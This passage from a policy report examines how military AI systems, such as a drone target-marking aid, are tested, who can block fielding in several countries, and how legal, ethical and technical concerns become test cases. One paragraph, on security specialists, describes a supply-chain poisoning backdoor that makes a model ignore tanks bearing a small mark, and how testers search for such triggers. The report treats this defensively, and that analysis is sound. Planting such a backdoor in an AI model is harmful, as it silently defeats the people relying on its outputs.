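- Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.
- Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks.
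- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI.

The Marine Corps said that the programme's tools weren't available on classified networks, where many military systems run. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

Ten uses can't represent the whole department, which knew of 378 in February 2026 and expected the true number to be higher. Some of the ten may also have been early projects that didn't have written requirements yet. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because a programme office that doesn't know whether anyone will watch the outputs has probably not designed the system to report them.

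In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). (The office has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November 2026.) The same under secretary oversees developmental testing and houses the team that removes barriers to AI. One official is therefore responsible for speeding up AI, checking it during development and making sure it is responsible. That may make coordination easier, but it also resembles the arrangement that Congress ended in 1983, in which the director of testing answered to the under secretary who developed the weapons. The main difference is that the operational test office is still separate, so its reduced capacity matters more.

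### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the American Director, who must by law report test results to Congress. Project teams arrange their own tests, with military users and contractors. The Ministry of Defence pays for all of this, including a long-term contract under which one company, QinetiQ, runs many of the test ranges.

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook for AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers all kinds of AI, including generative AI, and a system's whole life, from planning and data to testing, use and security. It requires each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer who answers for responsible AI. Teams assess the ethical risk of their proposals, and the riskiest go to the ministry's most senior officials or to ministers. The people who can refuse these proposals therefore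 have a broad view and can answer to Parliament, but they depend on the project team for most of their evidence.

British commanders have more independent protection from unsafe equipment than from ineffective equipment. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain set up an independent regulator for military aviation, and later a Defence Safety Authority that covers the other domains as well. The regulators can order a unit to stop an unsafe activity, so they could ground the reconnaissance drone if it was likely to crash and injure someone. They have no comparable role if the drone flies safely but its software misses half the tanks.

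### NATO, Japan, India and the European Union

NATO can set conditions for the systems it buys for its own headquarters, but it can't stop a member from fielding anything. In 2021 the allies agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. In 2022 they created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first tasks included developing a certification standard that developers could use to check a system against the principles. In a revised strategy in 2024, the allies addressed generative AI and called for a shared network of test facilities across the alliance. Common standards would be useful even if NATO couldn't enforce them. If Britain and Norway tested their vehicle aids in the same way, for example, each could use the other's results from tests over snow.

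| | United States | Britain | NATO's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, then each service's test agency | Project teams, users and contractors | NATO agencies and suppliers |
| Who pays the tester | Mostly the programme; the Director's office has its own budget | The ministry, mostly through the project | NATO's common budgets |
| Who can block fielding | The official in charge of the purchase; senior reviewers for autonomous weapons | Senior officials or ministers; regulators on safety grounds | The body that buys the system |
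| What needs a retest | Changes to the model or its setting, by policy | Changes throughout the system's life, by policy | No public rule |
| What the public can read | Policies; test reports until summer 2026 | Policies, but no regular test results | Principles and strategy |
| Is generative AI covered? | Not by the operational testing manual | Yes | In the strategy |

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how far the AI affects the use of force. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, which considers whether people stay involved, and then a technical review. The ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Putting the legal and policy review first is sensible, because a project that can never get approval stops before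 anyone pays for a test. The guidelines cover development, so they are less useful for a model that changes in service.

India's armed forces have had a framework called *Evaluating Trustworthy AI* since October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Public information about the framework is clearer on what evaluators should look for than on who could refuse a system that fell short.

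The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI compares standards and verification methods, but member states decide for themselves whether to use them.

### China and the international commitments

China has formal rules for testing military equipment, and a new version took effect in February 2022. They require performance tests, design approval, operational trials, approval for service, and assessment by units in service, in that order. On paper this resembles the American sequence, and the last stage could suit learned models well. All the bodies involved answer to the Central Military Commission, the top of the chain of command, and China doesn't publish test results comparable to the old American reports. Chinese specialists have discussed the problem with foreigners,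 for example in the CNAS expert group. Outsiders therefore know something about Chinese procedures and expert opinion, but almost nothing about how strictly China applies those procedures to AI. The lack of published results doesn't show that China tests little, or that it fields weapons sooner as a result.

International commitments on testing are general and voluntary. A US-led declaration of 2023, which nearly 60 states have endorsed, calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. About 60 countries, not including China, supported a text with similar aims at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's text, and the United States and China did not. None of these texts sets a minimum number of trials or lets one state inspect another's results. The closest thing to a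 binding duty to test is the legal review of new weapons, which requires some evidence about what a weapon does. A government that cuts its testing therefore breaks no international rule on testing, and the main checks on it are domestic.

### Does independent testing cost too much time?

Hegseth argues that slow procurement is itself a danger. His memo on the test office said that an internal review had found redundant functions that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made the wider argument, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A platoon without a vehicle aid also takes casualties, and those casualties don't appear in a test report. The services have their own test agencies, so from this point of view a second office that reads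 the same data and argues about the same plans adds little but delay.

Critics reply that the services are testing weapons they are themselves buying. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* says Congress created the office because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had embarrassed the army. It also notes that the army's new rifle is among the programmes no longer on the oversight list. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The critics argue that without independent testing, troops will be the ones who discover a weapon's faults.

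A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an independent test adds d months, and a sound system saves B lives a month. Let q be the chance that the system has a serious fault which only this test would catch, and H the lives that the fault would cost before the users traced it. The test is worth its delay if qH is greater than (1 − q)dB, which means that

q > dB / (H + dB).

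If a system would save two lives a month but a hidden fault would lose 40, a three-month test is worthwhile when the probability of the fault, q, is above 6/46, or about 13 per cent. If the test adds only one month, the threshold drops to about 5 per cent. If users would notice the fault quickly and only four lives would be lost, the threshold for the three-month test rises to 60 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the test always finds the fault. But the example shows that someone can favour a test for one system and oppose it for another on the same principle.

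Nobody has published good estimates of these quantities. The evidence on delay is quoted most often and is the easiest to misread. GAO found in June 2025 that the Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO attributes them to optimistic early assumptions that testing exposes, and describes testing as the "canary in the coal mine". If GAO is right, removing the tests would leave the problems in place and delay their discovery. Neither figure measures how many months the Director's office adds, which an argument for cutting the office would need to show.

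GAO's 2025 report also compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers from the start, repeatedly test and improve the product, use digital twins (computer models that match the real product), and continually ask users for feedback. The policies for major programmes and for the middle tier, which account for most of the spending on weapons, largely lacked these practices. The policies for the software and urgent-need routes included some of them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none by August 2026.

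GAO's comparison supports the advocates of speed on one point, since late testing in a single block is slow. The companies do better by testing earlier and more often, but reducing oversight isn't one of their practices. The comparison also doesn't settle the argument about independence. A company's testers work for the company, which still has a strong reason to listen to them because customers can return a bad product. A defence contractor with a signed contract has less to fear, and a soldier can't return a vehicle aid during a battle. GAO also compared written policies with company practice, and didn't measure whether military programmes that adopt the practices finish sooner.

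In his November 2025 overhaul of procurement, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise test facilities and adapt tests to the programme, which fits GAO's advice. He also ordered it to reduce test oversight, which GAO hadn't suggested. The department could do the first without the second. An independent tester who joins a project in its first months can see the data as they arrive, and may need only a few weeks at the end. If the same tester has to follow four programmes instead of two, they will probably join late and cause the delays that critics of testing complain about.

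The advocates of speed are right that the old procedure is too slow for AI, since a model may need an update every month and each test can take three. Agreed limits on what a developer may change without a full retest would help more than a general waiver. But a learned model's faults are easier for its developer and users to miss, which makes an outside check more valuable.

It would help most to know q, the share of systems in which independent testers find a serious fault that everyone else had missed. Researchers could start with the Director's annual reports, which go back decades, and record for each programme which faults the developer had already reported and how long each review took. The files that POGO saved would allow a first attempt for older weapons. For AI systems, the count depends on reports that the office has not yet written, and on whether anyone outside the Pentagon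 can read them.

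## How each discipline's concerns become tests

The authority to stop a system is of little use if nobody tests for the faults that would justify stopping it. Many of those faults lie outside engineering, and the people likely to notice them, such as lawyers or former platoon sergeants, seldom describe them in terms testers can use. For example, "be careful around farms" is sound advice for a platoon, but it doesn't specify anything a tester can measure.

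### From a concern to a test case

Suppose an adviser knows the district where the vehicle aid will operate and points out that many farmers there drive old army lorries. Testers can turn this remark into a test step by step.

| Step | The farmers' lorries |
|---|---|
| Concern | Farmers drive lorries that the army sold off years ago. |
| Hazard | The aid marks one, the operator reports it, and artillery fires on it. |
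| Measure | The share of such lorries, in civilian use, that the aid marks as military. |
| Threshold | At most 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. |
| Test cases | 149 different lorries, on roads and in farmyards, with no false mark. |
| What the test can't measure | Whether a particular lorry has soldiers under its cover. |

The aid may well fail, because the only visible difference between a farmer's lorry and an army one may be the paint. That result would still be useful, because the army could then forbid operators to report a lone lorry just because it has a box round it. Without the adviser, the test set might have contained no such lorries. Other concerns are better stated as claims than as hazards. For example, testers can take the claim that an operator can switch the boxes off at once and try to show that it is false.

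Setting the threshold is the hardest step because it requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, which no test can determine. Seraphin and Miles interviewed twelve specialists for *Toward a Balanced Approach* and argue that policy experts should help develop the metrics by which AI systems optimise their performance. At a panel summarised by Woodcock (2023) in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, asked what level of accuracy is sufficient, and compared with what. She warned that designers will have to answer such questions if nobody else does.

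### What each discipline would add

A statistician would ask about flights that are missing from the results. Suppose testers plan 120 flights but lose the video from 20, mostly in hilly country where the radio link fails. The aid finds the vehicle on 90 of the other 100. Its detection rate on the recorded flights is 90 per cent, but the rate over all 120 could be between 75 and 92 per cent, depending on what happened on the 20 without video. The statistician would have testers repeat those 20 flights with a recorder on board, but couldn't determine from the statistics how many missed tanks the army can tolerate.

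Human-factors specialists would look at what the frame drawn around an object on a video display hides from the operator. A thick frame around a tank can cover the people standing next to it. Testers could show operators the same video with a thick frame, a thin frame and no frame, and compare how often they notice the people. This would establish whether operators saw the people, but not whether it was lawful to fire.

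A social scientist who has worked in the area might know that families fleeing a battle travel in columns of covered lorries, much as infantry do. Testers would add footage of such columns to the test and count how often operators report them as military. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns of a similar confusion between utility trucks that soldiers have taken over and trucks full of fleeing civilians. Such local knowledge goes out of date, partly because people travel differently once they know drones are overhead.

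Ethicists ask, among other things, who is harmed by the errors. In the district with 2,000 civilian vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 20 false marks. If 200 of the vehicles are old army lorries and they attract 11 of those marks, their rate is 5.5 per cent, against 0.5 per cent for the other 1,800. Farmers who can afford only an old lorry are then eleven times as likely as their neighbours to have their vehicle falsely marked. An ethicist would have testers report the rate for each group and would press for a limit on the gap. Ethical theory doesn't settle how large a gap is tolerable, and an ethicist has no mandate to speak for the farmers.

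One worry for a security specialist is who labelled the training images. Someone in the supply chain could have taught the model to ignore any tank with a small white triangle on its hull. Ordinary test images would not reveal this, because none of them contains the triangle. Testers can paste thousands of marks onto images of tanks and look for one that makes recall drop sharply, though they can't try every mark. The specialist can show that an attack works but may not know whether the enemy would attempt it.

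A veteran of a reconnaissance platoon would know that soldiers dim their screens almost to black at night so the glow doesn't give them away. Testers would then repeat the night sessions at the lowest brightness and count the boxes operators overlook. Veterans know their own war best, but they may misjudge an enemy or a technology they have never encountered.

A lawyer would see that an attack can be unlawful even when the aid marks the target correctly. The aid may correctly mark an object as a tank while the tank's crew are climbing out with their hands up. The lawyer can say whom the law protects, but would need testers to find out how often operators overlook such a surrender.

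### What a weapons review needs from testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

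The vehicle aid isn't a weapon, but it may be a "means" of warfare. Lawyers commonly define that term as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability, and Buchan concludes that this includes software that helps people identify targets. On that reading, Britain would have to review the aid if artillery will fire on what it marks. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so the US Army might not have to review it.

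Legal reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) lists the evidence they should examine, including the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates and the area the weapon covers. The guide recommends drawing on military, medical, technical and environmental experts, and giving reviewers the power to order tests.

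Besides a learned model's failure rate, the reviewer needs to know in which conditions that rate holds, which version testers measured, how the model performed against attempts to deceive it and, as far as anyone can explain it, why the model succeeds. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement".

The developer holds much of this evidence. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that the duty to review stays with the state even if trade secrets prevent it from getting the information. An army would do better to write access into the contract than to ask for it later. The expert group whose recommendations CNAS published also wants test requirements that make it possible to judge legal compliance from the results.

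A reviewer can approve a system for use only under certain conditions, rather than approving or refusing it outright. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it is accurate, but only if testers report results for each condition.

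According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a legal review's finding that normal use of a system would be unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of using it. If the review finds the use lawful, decision-makers can still refuse the system on technical, operational or ethical grounds.

### Surrender as an error rate

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that machines can't recognise signs of surrender or injury, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes. The vehicle aid leaves that task to an operator, but it could make the operator worse at it. Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is recognised, or "in the circumstances, should be recognized", as out of the fight. This includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender. A suitable measure is the share of surrendering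 crews that operators using the aid report as targets without mentioning the surrender.

Volunteer crews can stage surrenders by waving a white cloth, climbing out with raised hands, or laying their rifles down in front of the vehicle. Other crews do something that looks similar, such as mending a track or stretching after a long drive, so that testers can identify operators who call everything a surrender. The testers know the right answer each time because they told the crew what to do.

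The threshold depends on a moral choice. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, describes three standards for an autonomous weapon. The weapon might have to recognise surrender as well as soldiers actually do in the field, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Testers can turn each standard into a maximum miss rate for the vehicle aid. Suppose that, at close range in daylight, operators without the aid miss 10 per cent of surrenders at wartime speed and 5 per cent when they take proper care, and that "almost perfectly" means missing 0.1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than the limit, testers need 29 staged surrenders without a miss for the first standard, 59 for the second and 2,995 for the third.

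Sparrow doesn't choose among the standards. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 seem closest to the standard of reasonable effort, and staging 2,995 surrenders in each condition is hardly practical. Suppose, then, that testers stage 59 in each of four combinations of range and light:

| Range | Light | Surrenders missed | Miss rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
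| Under 1 km | Daylight | 0 of 59 | 0% | 5% |
| Under 1 km | Dusk | 3 of 59 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 to 2 km | Daylight | 6 of 59 | 10% | 19% |
| 1 to 2 km | Dusk | 25 of 59 | 42% | 54% |

Only the aid's results at close range in daylight meet the 5 per cent standard. Reporting only the overall miss rate of 14 per cent would have hidden both this good result and the very poor one. The upper limits assume that trials are independent, so testers need many different operators and crews.

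The camera probably explains part of the pattern. At two kilometres, each pixel of the original camera covers about 18 centimetres, which is wider than a raised arm. Each pixel of the cheaper camera covers about 55 centimetres, so a whole person may be only one pixel wide.

Testers should run the same trials without the aid. If operators then miss just as many surrenders at long range and dusk, the boxes are not causing the misses. The lawyer still has reason to act, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The reviewer could approve the aid on condition that, at dusk or beyond one kilometre, someone looks at a reported vehicle from closer or with a better sensor before anyone fires on it.

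A later change to the aid may require another review. Buchan thinks only a material change requires one, while Australia's defence department wants autonomous weapons reviewed throughout their service life. Switching to the cheaper camera should count as a material change, because the approval was based on what operators could see with the old one.

The review should also list what the trials left out. The ICRC's position paper notes that states have never agreed on one way to surrender, and that some take a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Volunteers can perform only the gestures on the testers' list and can't convincingly reproduce the confused movements of someone in great pain. A feigned surrender may look exactly like a real one because, as Sparrow argues, recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Conn and colleagues add that more detailed datasets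 take more time and money, so testers will always have to leave some cases out.

### Why proportionality has no error rate

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Testers can't score proportionality the way they score recognition of surrender, because they can't stage a case that has a known right answer.

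If a tank beside a farmhouse with a family inside is about to fire on a bridge that a battalion is crossing, a commander might be able to attack it lawfully. If the tank has run out of fuel and the battle has moved on, the same attack would probably be excessive. A drone's image of the tank could be identical in both cases, so no label on the image can be right for both.

More information would not solve the problem. Someone who knew exactly how many people were in the house and what orders the tank had would still have to weigh lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Governments also disagree about what to count, and some insist on counting the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts.

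Testers could ask 50 commanders and lawyers to judge each case, then treat the majority verdict as the right answer. The test would then measure how often the system agrees with the panel's majority. If the panel split 26 to 24, it would make little sense to mark a system wrong for giving the same answer as the 24.

Testers can measure the quality of the facts that a commander weighs. They can count how often the display fails to show people near a vehicle, record how old an image is when it reaches headquarters, and compare the predicted blast area with the real one. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, made a similar distinction at the panel that Woodcock summarised. He said that a system can calculate safety or mission effectiveness, but people should still decide which matters more.

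### Methods that carry advice into engineering

Advisers and engineers don't have to invent the route from concern to test each time. Several methods already cover parts of it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA, a form of hazard analysis | Losses to avoid and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions, their possible causes and safety requirements | How likely each one is |
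| Value-sensitive design | The people a system affects and what matters to them | Design requirements | Which value wins in a conflict |
| The Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit | A team's answers to questions about its project | Concerns with priorities, remedies and means of assessment | What result is good enough |

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) comes from Nancy Leveson, the critic of assurance cases. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw the chain of control. For each action in the chain, they ask whether harm could result from omitting it, taking it when it is unsafe, taking it too early or too late, or ending it at the wrong time.

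For the vehicle aid, one such action is withdrawing a report. Suppose an operator reports a tank and its crew surrenders a minute later. The operator notices, but the software has no way to cancel a report, so the artillery fires even though the model, the camera and the operator all performed correctly. Testers would therefore add trials in which the crew surrenders after the report, and measure whether a cancellation reaches the guns in time. The lawyer would want the same trials, because attackers must do everything feasible to call off an attack once it is clear that the target is protected.

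The experts who found 50 extra safety issues in an uncrewed aircraft asked questions of this kind. But STPA starts from a list of losses, and if nobody lists the death of a surrendering crew, the analysis is unlikely to cover it. So the lawyer needs to be there when the analysts write the list.

Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers using this method identify the people who will use a system and those it will affect indirectly. They find out what these people value, partly through interviews and observation, and then examine how technical choices support or damage those values.

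Villagers under the drone's flight path are affected indirectly. They might want the army to keep its video so that someone can investigate a bad strike, but also to delete it because it shows who visits whom. One compromise is to keep footage of reported vehicles and delete the rest after 30 days. Testers can check the deletion by trying to recover the video on day 31. The method doesn't establish whether accountability matters more than privacy. An army also can't easily interview villagers in a country where it may have to fight, so refugees or aid workers may have to stand in for them.

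The *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) from CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, covers a project from its foundations to monitoring in service. Its main product is the "statement of concern", a sentence or two about a risk or an opportunity. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, teams estimate each concern's impact and likelihood, set its priority and propose remedies. They also check that there is a way to assess each concern, with benchmarks for success and failure. Johnson (2025), who led the responsible AI team, adds that users can filter the toolkit's questions by role and discipline.

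A statement for the vehicle aid might be "Operators may report surrendering crews at long range." Its impact is severe, the remedy is a second look, the assessment is the staged trial, and the benchmark is a miss rate of 5 per cent. The toolkit covers nearly every step of the route, but the team still has to work out the benchmark figure. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* offers about 70 tools as illustrations, without endorsing them, and a hurried team could choose one that measures something easy. CDAO also describes one set of risk questions as a guide to thinking, not as go/no-go criteria, so a team could answer them all without anyone deciding what would count as failure.

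### Are ethical principles too vague to test?

A common objection to testing ethics is that words like "responsible" and "equitable" are too vague to test, and that teams who turn them into a checklist will tick every item and feel safer than they should.

Even a precise measure can mislead. In Woodcock's record of the panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC noted that it is unlawful to target men simply because they are of a certain age and carry weapons in a certain area. Suppose a developer trains a model on records of strikes that followed this practice. The model might agree with 97 per cent of the records held back for testing, and the team could mark it as reliable when the test had measured only how well it reproduces an unlawful practice.

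Vague terms in a policy can also stop the wrong work. Seraphin and Miles describe the US government's 2014 pause in funding for "gain-of-function" research, which studies ways to change what a virus can do. The term was so broad that the pause also halted some work on vaccines for seasonal flu, although the policy was not meant to affect naturally occurring viruses.

Defenders of testing reply that a partial measure is still useful if testers state what it leaves out. The surrender trials cover only a few gestures, but in the example they show that operators miss 42 per cent of surrenders at long range and dusk. An army that waited until it could test every gesture would not have found this out.

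Both sides are partly right, because some of the Pentagon's AI principles are easier to test than others. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Testers can try this 59 times, sometimes with the radio link jammed, and time how long each shutdown takes. For "traceable", they can pick 20 old marks at random and ask staff to produce the image, the model version and the operator's decision for each. "Equitable" is harder to test because someone has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, but knowing that one group runs eleven times the risk of another is useful even before anyone sets that limit.

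"Responsible" means that staff should exercise appropriate judgement and care. The critics seem to be right that no plausible test covers this, and a tick beside it conveys almost nothing. It is better to leave it off the test report and ask the officer who approves the system to explain the decision in writing.

The defenders' reply also depends on each declared gap leading to a decision. In the surrender example, poor results led to a restriction on use, and the untested gestures should lead to a further restriction, another test or a named officer accepting the risk. If the gaps appear only in an appendix while the commander sees a green light on the summary page, the partial test creates the false comfort that critics predicted.

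Some concerns should not become tests. A person who believes that no machine should choose a human target would still believe it if the error rate fell to zero. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and Goussac and Liivoja argue that a national legal review can't settle questions about what the law should forbid. Governments still have to make those decisions when a system tests well.

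## How to organise expert consultation

A lawyer can get staged surrenders added to the test plan only if consulted before the army books the ranges. After the last test flight, the lawyer can do little more than report that those trials were not run. An army has five main ways to get advice in time.

| Form | What it is good for | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the test team | Daily decisions about the plan, the data and the display | Salaries for the length of the programme | The experts come to share the team's assumptions and its deadline |
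| Standing review board | Comparing many systems over several years | Staff, security clearances and members' time | It meets too seldom or too late, and its sponsor can replace it |
| One-off workshop | Finding concerns that nobody has listed | A few days for many people | Senior or talkative people dominate, and nobody follows up |
| Delphi survey | Putting the same questions to many scattered people | Several rounds over weeks or months | Busy experts drop out, and ratings lose the "it depends" |
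| Structured expert elicitation | A number that testers need and can't measure in time | Hours of careful estimates from each expert | A precise answer to a vague question |

### How each form works

For the first form, the test director lists the fields the plan needs, hires or borrows an expert from each, and gives them a say at fixed points, such as before anyone approves the list of test conditions. A psychologist who sits with the testers may notice in the first week that the frame on the display hides people. After a year, the same psychologist may no longer notice what a new operator finds strange, and may depend on the test director for their next job.

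Members of a standing board serve for a fixed term, read papers before each meeting, question the programme's staff and vote on findings. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth merged the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and Defense Science Board into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) described the merger as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups". The Defense Innovation Board had met in public and the Defense Science Board in private, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). A former senior official told Defense One that the new board would have less credibility with the public because its members were all white and mostly men.

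Workshops usually begin with short talks, after which small groups discuss a question and the organisers write up the results. The Pentagon's operational test office held one in 2023 for nearly a hundred people. Hearing from a hundred people for three minutes each would take five hours, so most of the work at an event that size has to happen in groups. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot on biosurveillance whose organisers put four or five people in each group and tried to include at least one expert from each category.

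A workshop record can also look more authoritative than it is. Proceedings from the National Academies report what named speakers said, without endorsement from the other participants or the institution. Aaron Roth's remarks on statistical guarantees, for example, come from proceedings, so they rest on his authority alone. In the Academies' consensus reports, by contrast, a committee agrees on findings and recommendations, and independent reviewers check them.

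In a Delphi survey, a method that grew out of American defence research, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers send back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. That is a respectable completion rate for a long survey, but the people who leave may be the busiest or those who disagree most with the majority. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists other weaknesses, including inconsistent definitions of consensus and the loss of conditions attached to an answer. For example, a lawyer who would accept a miss rate of 5 per cent in daylight but not at dusk may have to tick a single box that leaves out the distinction.

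Structured elicitation needs fewer people but more work from each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert studies the material and makes a first estimate alone. The organisers then hold a discussion of any large disagreements. Afterwards, the experts estimate again, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Experts don't have to agree or change their estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically.

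For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value L, a highest plausible value U, a best guess B, and their confidence C that the truth lies between L and U. Setting their own confidence is supposed to make them less overconfident. But one expert may be 60 per cent sure of an interval and another 90 per cent, so analysts often stretch or shrink the intervals to a common level S:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C, and new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C.

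An expert might give a best guess of 40 and be 60 per cent sure that the answer lies between 20 and 70. Extending both bounds away from the best guess in proportion to the confidence level gives an 80 per cent interval of about 13 to 80. This scaling is a convention, and the expert's actual uncertainty may not grow in proportion.

Quantitative estimates can take up many hours of an expert's time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single risk model required 50 estimates from each of nine cybersecurity experts, all with intervals and reasons. At five minutes per estimate, that is more than four hours for each expert, and the protocol has two rounds.

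*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes to avoid this cost by having language models play both the experts and the mediator. Organisers can then repeat a whole consultation with one input changed, which would be too much to ask of human experts. However, the simulated experts may not be independent, and the design effect applies to experts with correlated errors just as it does to images from the same flight. If the same model plays 20 experts and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent experts. A simulated panel might still help organisers find badly worded questions before consulting real experts.

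### Who took part in the best-known consultations

An appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) describes the year of consultation that produced the Pentagon's five AI ethics principles, which its testers have to consider. The organisers looked for experts from different disciplines who varied in how far they supported the department, and invited them to closed sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They planned a public session to go with each, but cancelled the Harvard one because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes notices of such meetings. A working group from about 25 organisations in and around the department met 13 times. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then "cross-examined" the draft and pointed out operational problems it might cause.

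The appendix lists 38 experts from the closed sessions, including an adviser from the Red Cross and a campaigner against autonomous weapons. Most of the others worked for American universities, companies or think tanks. One came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the Pentagon's testers, but nobody is listed as a serving operator or a member of a service's own test agency. Officers could give their views through the working group and the session for senior leaders, but junior operators, such as a corporal who watches drone video, were unlikely to attend either. None of the organisations on the list was based in a country where American forces were fighting.

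The board published transcripts of the public sessions. The appendix states that the experts in the closed sessions don't necessarily endorse the principles, but it doesn't record who objected to what. The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020. Defense One reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy doesn't mention them, so even a broad consultation couldn't bind a later defense secretary.

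Australia's defence science agency and air force, with a research centre, tried a more quantitative method at a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 104 people from 45 organisations took part. Each table of participants discussed one kind of military use. They used an online platform to post hypotheses about what AI should or shouldn't do, and others could add evidence, rate it and vote.

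Only 56 people used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and cast 964 votes, about 11 per hypothesis. To count towards the findings, a hypothesis needed more than two items of evidence, more than 11 contributors, a high enough evidence score and agreement from more than 80 per cent of voters. These criteria remove disputed ideas as well as weak ones. They would exclude a warning that a quarter of voters rejected, however good its evidence, or one that few people read. The organisers set the excluded hypotheses aside for later study, and shaped the rest into topics after further talks with defence officials.

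The organisers did not give command its own table because they thought it would overlap with the other topics and confuse civilians. They did acknowledge significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function. Participants still raised command when they discussed who is responsible for an AI system. Projects such as Agent Network now make the lack of a command table look like the workshop's most serious gap. The list of organisations includes arms companies, universities and the Red Cross, but no dedicated test agency and no campaign group against autonomous weapons.

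The workshop led to a checklist, a risk matrix and a template in which contractors explain how they will deal with legal and ethical problems and name their expert advisers. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) partly fills the gap by applying the method to a command system that was still only an idea. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) applies it to autonomous systems. Devitt co-wrote both papers, and two more of the second paper's six authors had spoken at the workshop. A trial by people with no stake in the method would be better evidence that it works.

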